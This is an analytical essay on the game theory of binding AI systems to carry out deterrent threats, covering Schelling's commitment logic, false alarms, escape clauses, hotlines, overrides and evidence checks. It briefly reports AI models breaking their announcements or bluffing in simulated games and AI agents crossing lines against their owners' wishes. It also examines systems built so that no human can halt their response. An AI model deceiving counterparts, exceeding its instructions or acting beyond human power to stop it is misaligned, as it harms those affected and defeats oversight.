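# Escape clauses, hotlines and overrides for AI systems committed to carrying out threats

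## Why bind an AI system to carry out a threat, and how can that go wrong?

A deterrent threat is one party's announcement that it will harm another if the other takes a stated action. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a threat is credible if its target expects the threatener to carry it out. Many threats are not credible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. For example, a firm that threatens a ruinous price war over a rival's small discount would usually rather tolerate the discount once the rival has made it. A party that makes a threat but would back down if tested is a bluffer.

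A party can avoid bluffing through commitment, an arrangement that makes it carry out a stated action later even if it would then prefer not to. AI systems offer new ways to do this, because a program can respond to a trigger without anyone asking whether the response still makes sense. A committed policy is a rule built into an AI system that fixes how it responds to a trigger, whatever the consequences at the time. The committed side is the party whose system must respond, and the other side is the party it threatens. If the other side believes the system will follow the policy, it avoids setting off the trigger, and the system never has to respond. But a mistaken trigger sets off the same response as a real one, and the committed side has deliberately given up the power to stop it.

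### Schelling's argument for binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the case for commitment in the 1950s. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he uses "threat" only for an act that the threatener would clearly prefer not to carry out when the time comes. A property owner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may well doubt it.

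Game theorists express the doubt that a threat would be carried out through subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects. A threat that would harm the threatener if carried out fails this condition, because once the forbidden act has happened, the threatener does better by doing nothing.

A party can make its threat credible by giving up the option to back down. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe that he will walk away at $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher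 price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet leaves the buyer worse off in every case except the one he expects, in which the seller accepts $16,000.

A threat works the same way, except that it fixes a reaction to what somebody else does. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) traces much of later game theory to this point. He quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of its founders, who credit Schelling with first showing how much depends on being able to make firm commitments.

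### A standing example

Suppose that in each period the other side can cross a line that the committed side wants to protect. The other side gains 10 by crossing. A response reduces the other side's payoff by 40 and the committed side's by 30. A violation, meaning a real and deliberate crossing, also does the committed side harm H, which no response can undo.

| What happens in a period | Other side | Committed side |
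|---|---|---|
| No crossing, no response | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, no response | +10 | −H |
| Crossing, then response | 10 − 40 = −30 | −H − 30 |
| No crossing, but a false alarm sets off the response | −40 | −30 |

If the threat is not binding, the side that made it has no reason to carry it out after the other side crosses. H is already lost and can't be recovered, and carrying out the threat would lose another 30, so it does nothing. The other side can work this out in advance, so it crosses and gains 10.

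If a committed policy carries out the response automatically, the other side gets −30 by crossing and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. The committed side then suffers neither H nor the 30.

The committed side's loss does not affect that calculation. If it stood to lose 300 instead of 30 by responding, the other side would still compare −30 with 0 and still hold back. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had treated a threat as plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. He argued that a party can bind itself to an act that would hurt it far more than its adversary, and that the threat works as long as the adversary believes it and nothing goes wrong.

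### What a committed AI policy could be

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) divide the devices that could hold AI agents to their word into those that fix an agent's strategy and those that penalise it for departing from what it announced. Code without an override is of the first kind, because the program watches for the trigger and starts the response, and its owner has kept no command to stop it. Schelling's equivalent is a driver who has sped up so much that he can no longer stop for the car ahead.

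A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when a stated condition holds, could supply the penalty. The owner deposits a sum and forfeits it if the response does not follow. In the running example, the deposit has to be larger than 30. With a smaller deposit, the owner would lose less by forfeiting it than by responding, and the other side can work this out.

A threatener can also delegate retaliation. Schelling mentions giving sadists the authority to punish, or giving an insurance company one's claims, so that whoever makes the final decision has a motive to go ahead. An AI agent that has orders to retaliate and does not share its owner's losses could serve the same purpose, provided the owner cannot recall it. The loosest form of commitment is to train a model so that it usually retaliates against a certain provocation, because only the training maintains that disposition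 and more training could remove it.

The adversary has to be able to see the commitment. Schelling calls a commitment the adversary cannot see a needless surrender of flexibility, and a trained disposition is hard to show. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that other agents cannot interpret the millions of parameters in a neural network policy, and they propose writing policies as readable source code instead. An adversary could inspect such code, whereas it would have to infer a trained disposition from past behaviour or take the owner's word for it.

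It is disputed whether today's AI agents are firmly committed to anything they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three frontier models through six repeated games and found that the same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty for sending and cannot be checked.

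There is some evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems appeared to gain credibility because they reduced human control. These were survey experiments, so they measured how respondents judged a hypothetical threat, and a government facing a real one may act differently.

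Payne's own results give less support to deterrence. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and when both sides were highly credible, the conflict sped up. Each turn, though, the models chose a public signal and a private action separately, and the two did not have to match, so every player could still bluff. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how an adversary would respond to a system that has no choice left, but it is a reason not to assume that AI systems that are threatened will reason like the other side in the table.

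### How a commitment misfires

Limiting discretion over a threat makes it more credible but also harder to stop if it is triggered by mistake. Schelling advises a threatener to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out the threat, because the adversary will expect any discretion to end in leniency. He adds that the threat must depend on visible deeds rather than intentions, and sometimes on a deed that does not matter in itself, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A committed policy built on this advice responds to a trigger that stands in for the violation, so it can carry out the threat when no violation has occurred.

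The simplest misfire is a false alarm, when the trigger fires even though the other side did not do the forbidden thing, perhaps because a sensor failed or software misread a harmless message. Schelling's examples are a gun that goes off before the burglar has had time to comply and a guard dog that bites a passer-by. In his model, the dog's readiness to bite passers-by rises in proportion to its readiness to bite intruders, so a firmer threat also causes more accidents.

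Reports that pass through several AI systems may pick up errors along the way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The test shows how errors accumulate along a chain, but it doesn't measure the error rate of a warning system, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and restyling an article for teenagers distorts it more than relaying an alarm would.

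In the standing example, each period carries a 2% chance of a false alarm. The committed side loses an average of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 per period, and the other side loses an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 despite doing nothing wrong. The threat still deters the other side, because an average of −0.8 for holding back is far better than −30 for crossing the line. Binding also remains worthwhile for the committed side as long as H, its loss per period from leaving the line unprotected, is above 0.6.

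The average loss of 0.6 per period makes the harm look milder than it is, because the committed side loses nothing in most periods and 30 at once when a false alarm triggers its response. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes one half by the 35th period. The committed side's own loss from responding was irrelevant to deterrence, but it matters when there are false alarms. A response that lost it 300 instead of 30 would deter no better and would raise its average loss to 6 per period.

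An accidental act by the other side is a different kind of failure because the trigger is accurate, so better sensors do not help. The other side did cross the line, but nobody there decided to. For example, a unit may have acted without orders, or an AI agent may have gone beyond its instructions. Payne built such accidents into his crises by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. The affected player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Responding to an accident punishes an act that no threat could have deterred, except perhaps by discouraging carelessness.

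A third party that would benefit from the two sides damaging each other can also forge evidence of a violation, so that the committed system carries out its threat. Such forgeries have no fixed rate like the 2% above, because their number depends on what the forger stands to gain and how hard the trigger is to imitate. A side that publishes its trigger to deter violations also shows forgers what evidence to fake. The forger may not need direct access to the sensors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that errors planted by a malicious agent could spread through some networks of AI agents.

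Two parties can make incompatible commitments without either making an error. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter. Each is bound by an offer once he signs it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer commits to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller commits to accept no less than $19,000 before either letter arrives, they lose a sale that both wanted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) foresees an "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants from different providers make and can execute. It uses the old example of two drivers heading for each other. One can throw his steering wheel out of the car so that the other must swerve, but if both do this, they crash.

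In the running example, a collision would mean that the other side's system must cross the line every period, whatever the threat. Each period, the other side would end up with −30 and the committed side with −H − 30. This loss would recur every period until someone could undo one of the commitments, whereas a false alarm happens only about once in fifty periods. Schelling thought the prospect of such a deadlock would make parties wary of binding themselves. That is somewhat reassuring if each side can see what the other is about to do.

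### Stopping a response that nobody wants

Three remedies would restore some power to stop the response. An escape clause is a condition, written in advance, under which the policy does not carry out its response, such as proof that the trigger was an error. A hotline is a standing channel between adversaries for urgent messages in a crisis. The other side can use it to explain what happened before the response begins. An override is a power to stop a committed response, which may be held by one party, several parties jointly or an outsider.

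Each of them is also a possible way out after a real violation. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment, and that any loophole the adversary can see weakens the threat from the start. In the running example, calling a violation a false alarm would save the committed side 30 and the other side 40, so the other side would support the claim. If the other side expects this, it again stands to gain 10 by crossing the line, and the committed side's threat is again a bluff.

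## When does an escape clause turn a commitment back into a bluff?

A threat can still deter when some violations go unpunished. In the running example, the other side gains 10 from a violation if no response follows, and a response reduces its payoff by 40. A one-in-four chance of a response is enough to cancel the gain, because 0.25 × 40 = 10. An escape clause, hotline or override therefore turns the commitment back into a bluff only if it lowers the chance of a response to a violation below about one in four.

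### How many violations can go unpunished?

A channel is any device that can cancel the response. A rightful release cancels the response to a false alarm, and a wrongful release cancels the response to a violation. The share of false alarms that end in a rightful release is t, and the share of violations that end in a wrongful release is f. The numbers extend the standing example and do not describe any real system.

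If the other side crosses the line, it gains 10 and suffers the response with probability 1 − f, so on average it gets 10 − 40(1 − f). If it holds back, it still faces the 2% chance of a false alarm, and the channel fails to release a share 1 − t of those. Its average payoff is then −40 × 0.02(1 − t). Holding back is at least as good as crossing if

1 − f ≥ 10/40 + 0.02(1 − t).

The left side is the chance that a violation leads to a response. On the right, 10/40 is the gain from a violation divided by the damage from the response, and the last term is the chance that the other side suffers the response despite doing nothing wrong.

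Suppose the channel releases 90% of false alarms. The right side is then 0.252, so f may reach about 0.75. The threat would still deter even if three in four violators could escape. Mistaken responses would fall from about one in 50 periods to one in 500, and the committed side's average loss from them from 0.6 to 0.06 per period. The high f does no harm as long as the threat works, because there are no violations to release.

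This margin is wide because the response is severe. If the response inflicts a loss of 20 on the other side instead of 40, f can be at most about 0.5. If the loss is 12, f can be at most about 0.16, and below about 10 the threat fails even if the channel never releases a violation. The margin also narrows when the adversary has more to gain. If crossing is worth 30 to it and the response inflicts a loss of 40, f can be at most about 0.25. Running a channel close to the limit would be unwise because the committed side seldom knows exactly what crossing is worth to its adversary.

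The share of crossings that the channel releases, f, also isn't fixed, because the other side chooses how to cross. Suppose the channel releases 10% of open crossings but 80% of crossings that look like an equipment fault. The chance of a response to a disguised crossing is then 0.2, below the 0.252 needed to deter it, so the other side will disguise its crossings. A test on past incidents might have put f at 10% because nobody yet had a reason to fake a fault. Deterrence depends on the value of f for the violation that is easiest to excuse.

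A sensor that misses violations reduces the same margin. If it misses one violation in five, the chance of a response is 0.8(1 − f), and f can be at most about 0.69.

### Why punishing the innocent weakens a threat

The deterrence condition can also take this form:

(1 − f) − 0.02(1 − t) ≥ 10/40.

The threatened side compares its chance of suffering the response if it crosses the line with its chance of suffering it if it doesn't. The threat deters through the difference between these chances, so responding by mistake weakens deterrence just as missing a violation does.

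Economists have long studied this problem in courts. Png (1986), in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, and Polinsky and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*, both analyse the incentives of people who know that courts make mistakes. In the standard theory, as summarised by Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. In the standing example, raising the chance of an undeserved response by one percentage point exactly cancels the deterrent effect of raising the chance of a deserved one by the same amount.

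Rightful releases can therefore make a threat succeed when it would otherwise narrowly fail. Suppose a channel releases 74% of violations and no false alarms. The difference is 0.26 − 0.02 = 0.24, so the other side crosses. If the same channel also releases 90% of false alarms, the difference rises to 0.26 − 0.002 = 0.258, and the other side holds back.

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, though, even a perfect t raises the highest tolerable f by only two percentage points. The main reason to release false alarms is to avoid the damage they do, which in the standing example totals 70 across the two sides each time. The effect on deterrence is large only when the trigger is poor. If false alarms occurred in 30% of periods, the highest tolerable f would be 0.45 if none of them were released and 0.72 if 90% were.

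In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004) reports the traditional view that wrongful conviction lowers deterrence because it reduces the benefit of being innocent. That reasoning requires the risk of a mistake to fall mainly on those who hold back. In the running example it does, because a side that crosses the line has already set off the only response it can suffer in that period. But if a forger could set off a second response whether or not that side had crossed, the risk would lower its payoffs from crossing and from holding back by the same amount, leaving its choice unchanged.

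### When the committed side can cancel

So far, t and f have been fixed numbers. But if the committed side decides each case itself, t and f depend on what it wants once the trigger has fired.

If using the cancel command carries no penalty, cancelling leaves the committed side 30 better off after both a false alarm and a real violation, so it cancels in both cases and both t and f rise to 1. The other side expects no response and crosses, which leaves the committed side where it was before it bound itself. Better information would not help, since the committed side would cancel even if it knew the violation was real.

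A promise by the owner to cancel only after false alarms amounts to a threat to respond after violations, and the owner would again prefer not to carry out that threat.

A revocation cost is what a party loses by withdrawing from its own commitment, such as a deposit or standing with its allies. If the cost is the same whatever set off the trigger, it cannot prevent the owner from withdrawing after a real violation while still allowing withdrawal after a false alarm. Suppose the owner avoids a loss of 30 by withdrawing. It will then withdraw after both false alarms and violations if the revocation cost is 20, and after neither if it is 40.

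| What cancelling costs the committed side | After a false alarm | After a violation | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cancels | Cancels | No |
| 20 in both cases | Cancels | Cancels | No |
| 40 in both cases | Responds | Responds | Yes, but false alarms also lead to responses |
| 20 after a false alarm, 40 after a violation | Cancels | Responds | Yes |

Schelling's house buyer made a bet with a flat cost of this kind, because he would forfeit the same sum for any price above his limit. The bet works against a seller who is only pretending he can't accept $16,000. If the seller really can't, the bet prevents a sale that both of them wanted, because the buyer can't make an exception for an honest seller without forfeiting the full sum.

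An escape clause can separate false alarms from violations only if it depends on something that differs between them, such as evidence. For example, the code might cancel the threat only if a sensor log shows a particular fault, and such logs might exist for 90% of false alarms and 5% of violations. The owner's wish to save 30 then no longer affects the decision, provided the owner can't create such a log. The other side must also be unable to create one, because a cancellation would save it 40.

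A flat revocation cost can also work if the committed side has more reason to respond to a real violation than to a false alarm. Suppose responding to a violation recovers something worth 15 to the committed side, for example by driving an intruder out of its network. It then loses a net 15 by responding to a violation and still loses 30 by responding to a false alarm. With a flat revocation cost of 20, it responds after violations and cancels after false alarms. With no revocation cost, it would cancel in both cases.

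A limit on use caps the number of wrongful releases but does not make the owner choose well. If the owner may cancel once in 50 periods, it will cancel at the first trigger, real or false, because a certain saving of 30 now is better than a possible saving of 30 later. Trade agreements and monetary policy rules with escape clauses use both costs and limits. The remaining option is to give the decision to someone who does not lose 30 from the response, although the two sides might still agree to call the response off.

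A random revocation cost can preserve deterrence even if it doesn't distinguish real triggers from false alarms. Suppose nobody knows the cost until the trigger fires, when it is prohibitive with probability q and zero otherwise. The owner then responds to a share q of all triggers. The threat deters if q − 0.02q is at least 0.25, so q must be at least about 0.255. At that value, the owner would still respond to about one in four false alarms, but would escape the rest without having to prove anything. The scheme fails if the owner can influence or predict the cost.

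### Revocable commitments in bargaining models

Bargaining theorists have studied the penalties for revoking a commitment more closely than anyone else. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) uses one of Schelling's examples, in which union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members before wage talks. The officials can still accept less than $2, but Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, points out that a union leader who does so may lose his job. This risk strengthens the leader's position, because the employer knows that the leader would rather accept a strike than a small offer.

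Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned the idea into a formal game. As Dutta describes it, two players simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum. If the demands exceed that sum, each player either sticks to its demand or backs down at a cost. A player learns its own cost only after making its demand, and never learns the other's. Like the deposit above, the cost is flat, meaning it does not depend on how much the player concedes.

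Dutta reworks this game with a cost that is either zero or larger than the whole sum. Let q be each player's chance of the high cost. There is always an equilibrium in which each player demands (1 + q)/2 of the sum and they deadlock with probability q². For q = 0.3, each demands 65% and they deadlock 9% of the time. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, because the gamble of raising a demand is worth taking. For q = 0.3, a player who raises its demand has a 21% chance of winning, which happens when it draws the high cost and its opponent does not, and only a 9% chance that both draw the high cost.

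Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008. In their model, attempting a commitment slightly lowers a player's payoff, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the player demands. If attempts always succeed, one player may commit to taking everything while the other gives way. But suppose attempts fail 10% of the time. A player who faces a demand for everything gets nothing by staying flexible if the rival's commitment holds. By trying to commit too, it wins everything when its own commitment holds and the rival's fails. So both players try to commit, and both commitments hold 81% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes such clashes as potentially unavoidable when players can attempt commitments only before the talks and can't be sure of success.

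Two rivals who both run committed AI systems should worry that a small, random chance of one system standing down gives the other side a reason to bind itself as well. This result does not carry over directly to the standing example, in which only one side makes a threat and the other decides whether to cross. But Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, treats the wider finding that waste can be unavoidable when commitments are costly and may fail as the main lesson of recent work.

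Conflict is avoidable in some models with revocable commitments. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) assumes that each player can revoke its demand at a cost and finds a single equilibrium in which a player's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking. In Dutta's version, both players know the costs from the start, and the cost increases with the amount conceded. The players then always reach agreement, and the costs affect only how they divide the sum.

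In the simplest case of Dutta's model, the penalty for backing down is proportional to the concession. If player 1 loses k₁ for each unit it concedes from its original demand, and player 2 loses k₂, player 1's equilibrium share lies between k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂). With k₁ = k₂ = 1, it gets between one third and two thirds. If k₁ rises to 3 and k₂ stays at 1, it gets between 60% and 80%. Each player therefore wants a high penalty for itself and a low one for its opponent. An extreme demand is still a mistake, because it leaves the opponent so little that conceding is worse for the opponent than deadlock.

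Dutta also studies cases where players make their demands without knowing how much they would lose by backing down, but learn this almost exactly before anyone has to concede. His example is the campaign of the Indian activist Anna Hazare for an anti-corruption law. Nobody knew at first how the public would react. Polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare would lose a great deal of credibility by backing down and that the government would lose less, and the government gave way. In one version of the model, both players would lose the same amount, which can take any value in a range, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of it. Dutta finds no deadlock in equilibrium in this version as long as neither player randomises its demand. A player who demands more makes it harder for its opponent to concede, so both have reason to moderate their demands. That reason disappears in Ellingsen and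 Miettinen's model, where the chance of success is the same for every demand.

Muthoo's and Dutta's assumption that the cost rises with the concession could avoid the problem of the flat cost. In Dutta's model, a player who concedes nothing incurs no cost. For a threat, the cost of cancelling would then be low after a false alarm, when the other side has taken nothing, and high after a real violation. Such a cost matches the last row of the table. But whoever imposes it has to know whether the other side committed a violation. In a wage negotiation, everyone can compare the demand with the settlement. After a disputed alarm, voters or allies may have only the owner's account, and the owner will say that every cancellation was justified.

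These bargaining models also leave out the main reason for having an exit, which is to back down from a commitment triggered by an error, such as a faulty sensor reading. Players in the models make their demands deliberately and know what each has demanded, so such errors never occur. The models are informative about the leverage a party loses by having an exit, but they don't estimate the harm it prevents.

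Laboratory evidence suggests that people do not use commitments as ruthlessly as the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide €12. One proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should then demand €10, but responders asked for about half or slightly more. In late rounds, nearly all pairs reached agreement when responders could commit, while rejections remained common when they could not. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. An AI system that optimises its owner's payoff may have neither motive, so the results are only weak reassurance about such systems.

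They also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to an escape clause. Responders chose a minimum acceptable offer and the cost of backing down from it, and proposers saw both. Many responders chose a cost so low that they would do better to back down than to reject a poor offer. Proposers conceded more to responders whose cost was high enough to make their minimum credible, which suggests that a low cost of backing down weakens a bargaining position when the other side can see it.

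### Does installing an exit reveal a bluffer?

An adversary may draw conclusions from an escape clause before anyone uses it. A bluffer always has one, since a party that can't back down isn't bluffing, but a committed party may also install one to protect against false alarms while remaining ready to respond to violations. An adversary who sees a cancel command in the code therefore has to guess whether its owner is bluffing.

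Suppose the other side initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent is committed, and that committed parties install an exit half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an opponent with an exit is committed is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

Ignoring the small effect of false alarms, the other side holds back if it sees at least a 25% chance of a response, so one third is enough. If its initial estimate was 30%, the exit lowers this to about 18% and the other side crosses, although 30% would have deterred it without the exit. Under these assumptions, the threat still deters with an exit in place only if the initial estimate is at least 40%.

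The table gives the revised estimate after the other side sees an exit, for different habits among committed parties.

| Initial chance that the opponent is committed | If all committed parties install an exit | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% |

If every committed party has an exit, having one reveals nothing about the owner and doesn't make it look weaker. A law or industry standard that required a cancel command in every system would have this effect. Where exits are rare, having one does make the owner look weaker, and the first committed party to add one puts its threat at the greatest risk.

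This suspicion also lowers the rate of wrongful releases, f, at which a threat still works. The other side now multiplies the chance that its opponent is committed by the chance that a committed opponent's channel upholds the response. With a one-third chance of commitment, (1/3) × (1 − f) must be at least 0.25, so f can be at most 0.25. When the other side was certain of the commitment, f could be as high as about 0.75.

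An adversary who can inspect the code should learn more from what kind of exit it has than from whether it has one. A bluffer needs a command that cancels the threatened response at will. If the code cancels the response only on evidence that the owner can't produce, the owner would have to respond to most violations and so would not be bluffing. If the adversary can't inspect the code, a bluffer can hide the command and claim to have none, so the absence of a visible exit proves little.

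The discussion so far treats the threat as a single event. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) divides models of commitment into those where players commit by explicit moves and those where players are unsure whether an opponent is a committed type. The second approach goes back to two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, about a firm that faces a series of possible competitors. An ordinary firm loses money by fighting a competitor, but the competitors suspect that this firm might be the kind that always fights. The ordinary firm may then fight early on to keep that suspicion alive among later competitors.

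By the same reasoning, a threat that an exit has weakened can still deter. Suppose the other side's estimate has fallen to 18% and two periods are left. In the last period, a bluffer has no reason to respond. In the first, it may respond at a loss of 30 to look committed, if H, the harm from another crossing, is greater than 30. In equilibrium, a bluffer responds to a first crossing about 64% of the time, which leaves the other side's estimate at exactly 25% after a response. Counting both types, the first crossing meets a response about 71% of the time, so the other side holds back. With two periods left, any initial estimate above 0.25², or about 6%, deters the first crossing.

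This works only if the exit is optional, so that the system can carry out the response as well as cancel it. The bluffer must also value future deterrence enough to accept the loss. If H is below 30, the bluffer gives up its reputation at the first test, and the 18% estimate is too low again.

Each cancellation also changes the other side's later estimate of the chance that the threatening party is committed. Suppose that estimate starts at one third, and a committed party's channel cancels the response to 90% of false alarms and 10% of violations. The other side knows whether it crossed the line. If the response is cancelled after a false alarm, its estimate falls only slightly, to 31%, because both a committed party and a bluffer would usually cancel. After a real violation, it falls to about 5%, because a committed party would rarely have cancelled. Other potential violators may not know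 which of the two happened, so a bluffer that cancels after a violation can tell them that the alarm was false and keep more of its reputation with them than with the side that crossed the line.

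## Can a mistake be proved in time to stop the response?

An escape clause that depends on evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the response starts. In the standing example, suppose investigators can disprove 90% of false alarms within an hour but only half of them within ten minutes. A system that waits ten minutes would respond by mistake five times as often as one that waits an hour.

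How long it takes to prove a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A party claiming a mistake may mean that nobody crossed the line, that the other side crossed it by accident, or that the committed system malfunctioned.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence | Who might forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | An independent sensor, or the undamaged target | Mostly the committed side, sometimes outsiders | A violator that can hide its traces, or a committed side that wants to avoid losing 30 |
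| It was an accident | Orders, messages, an AI agent's instructions and logs | The other side | The other side, which would avoid losing 40 and keep its gain of 10 |
| The committed system malfunctioned | Its code, input data and fault records | The committed side | The committed side, or a violator that can cause the fault |

### Nothing happened, or nobody meant it

A claim that nothing happened is the easiest to check, because a real crossing of the red line usually leaves evidence. If a sensor reports that a missile has destroyed a radar station, the committed side can call the station to check that it is still there, without its adversary's help.

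Suppose a second sensor misses 5% of real crossings and raises a false alarm in 2% of periods, independently of the first. If the policy cancels the response whenever the second sensor detects nothing, it stops 98% of responses to false alarms. Mistaken responses fall from one period in 50 to one in 2,500, while a violator still faces a 95% chance of a response. The improvement is smaller if both sensors can fail together. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, such as a bug in shared software, mistaken responses occur in about one period in 420.

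To exploit a clause that calls off the response when a second sensor finds no violation, a violator has to disable that sensor or leave no trace. The clause should therefore require a report from a sensor that is known to be working. If a missing report counted as proof, a violator could stop the response by cutting the sensor's cable. Some violations also leave little evidence, such as when a thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. Calling off the response because a sensor found nothing is therefore safer when the threat protects a border than when it protects a secret.

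After an accidental crossing, the sensors are right that the line was crossed, and the dispute is about whether the other side intended it. The other side holds the evidence, and can produce a written order not to cross the line, but can't prove that nobody gave the opposite order by word of mouth. AI agents make this harder, because an owner can give an agent a goal that makes a crossing likely and later produce instructions that never mention one. An agent may also cross the line deliberately against its owner's wishes, so a clause that excuses unintended crossings has to state whose intention counts.

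If the clause excuses accidents, a violator has reason to make a deliberate violation look like one, for example by blaming an equipment fault. The committed side could demand stronger proof, but it would then punish more genuine accidents, because an innocent party may have no better records than a guilty one.

A claim of malfunction has the opposite weakness, because the committed side holds nearly all the evidence and saves 30 if it finds a fault. The other side therefore has reason to expect that it will find one. A fault also does not rule out a violation, because an attacker may have caused it. If any detected fault cancelled the response, the other side could break the system and then cross the line. The evidence has to show that the fault produced the alarm, for example because the incoming data match a stored test file.

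### Paying for accidents

If the other side must pay compensation, the committed side does not need to determine intent. Suppose the other side owes 12 for every crossing, deliberate or not, and the response follows only if it fails to pay. Lawyers call this strict liability. The other side now gains 10 from a deliberate crossing but owes 12, so it holds back even if it knows that the committed side will believe any claim that the crossing was an accident.

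Both sides also do better after a genuine accident. The other side pays 12 instead of losing 40, and the committed side receives 12 instead of losing 30. The other side still has a reason to prevent accidents, which it would lose if the clause excused them without payment. The automatic response makes the debt enforceable, because refusing to pay would be worse than paying.

The compensation can be smaller if some staged accidents fail to convince. If 80% succeed and the other 20% lead to the response, a staged accident is worth 10 − 0.8c − 0.2 × 40 to the other side, where c is the compensation. This is negative if c is above 2.5.

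But the committed side has to guess what a crossing is worth to its adversary. If it is worth 30, the adversary will pay a charge of 12 and cross. Money may also be a poor substitute for what the line protects, such as lives. And a party that receives 12 for each crossing has some reason to provoke or invent crossings. Compensation removes the need to prove intent, but somebody still has to prove that a crossing occurred and who was responsible.

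### Paying to check a claim

Economists call the problem of checking what only one party knows "costly state verification." Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between people whose resources are private unless someone pays to verify them. The parties agree beforehand when verification will take place and then submit to it.

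The best-known application is debt. The lender examines the borrower's accounts only if the borrower fails to repay a fixed sum, and then takes whatever assets remain. An escape clause could likewise require an inspection only when somebody claims that an alarm was a mistake.

Inspecting some claims at random may be enough. Reliable inspections deter false claims if inspectors check more than a quarter of all accident claims, which is the same threshold as for the response itself. If each inspection costs 4, checking just over a quarter of claims costs slightly more than 1 per claim on average. If inspectors detect only 80% of false claims, they have to check more than 31% of all accident claims.

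However, the committed side may not want to inspect the claim, because once the trigger has fired, accepting it unexamined saves both the 30 and the inspection fee. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, analyse lending when a contract cannot fix the lender's monitoring in advance. In equilibrium, lenders are sometimes lenient and borrowers sometimes default even though they could pay. By the same logic, an escape clause has to make both the inspection and the response automatic, or violators will count on leniency.

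Inspectors also make mistakes. Duncan and Nolan find that standard debt is often still the best contract when penalties may be wrongful. Compensation is similar, since the other side owes a fixed sum and nobody examines its motives if it pays. The comparison with lending is loose, though, because a lender can usually wait a month to see the accounts, while a committed system may have to respond within minutes.

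### Showing records without exposing secrets

An innocent party may refuse an inspection that would clear it, because its records also contain information that could be used against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries bargain over territory. The second country has either a strong or a weak army, and it also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. The first country doesn't know which place, and it won't risk a surprise attack on a guess because it would lose more if wrong than it would gain if right. Inspectors sent to assess the army would learn where the site is. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a second country that has one will therefore keep the inspectors out and the two will go to war, even though both would do better with a settlement based on the army's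 true strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment covering both what an agent reveals and what it does. Each agent submits a program that can take account of the other's program. The program reveals its agent's information only if the other program will also reveal its own and then carry out the agreed action. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure while being punished, including efficient outcomes.

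Under an escape clause, the other side's program could open its logs only to a program committed to cancelling the response if the logs showed an accident, and to not exploiting anything else in them. An innocent party would then have less to fear from an inspection, so a refusal would be more suspicious.

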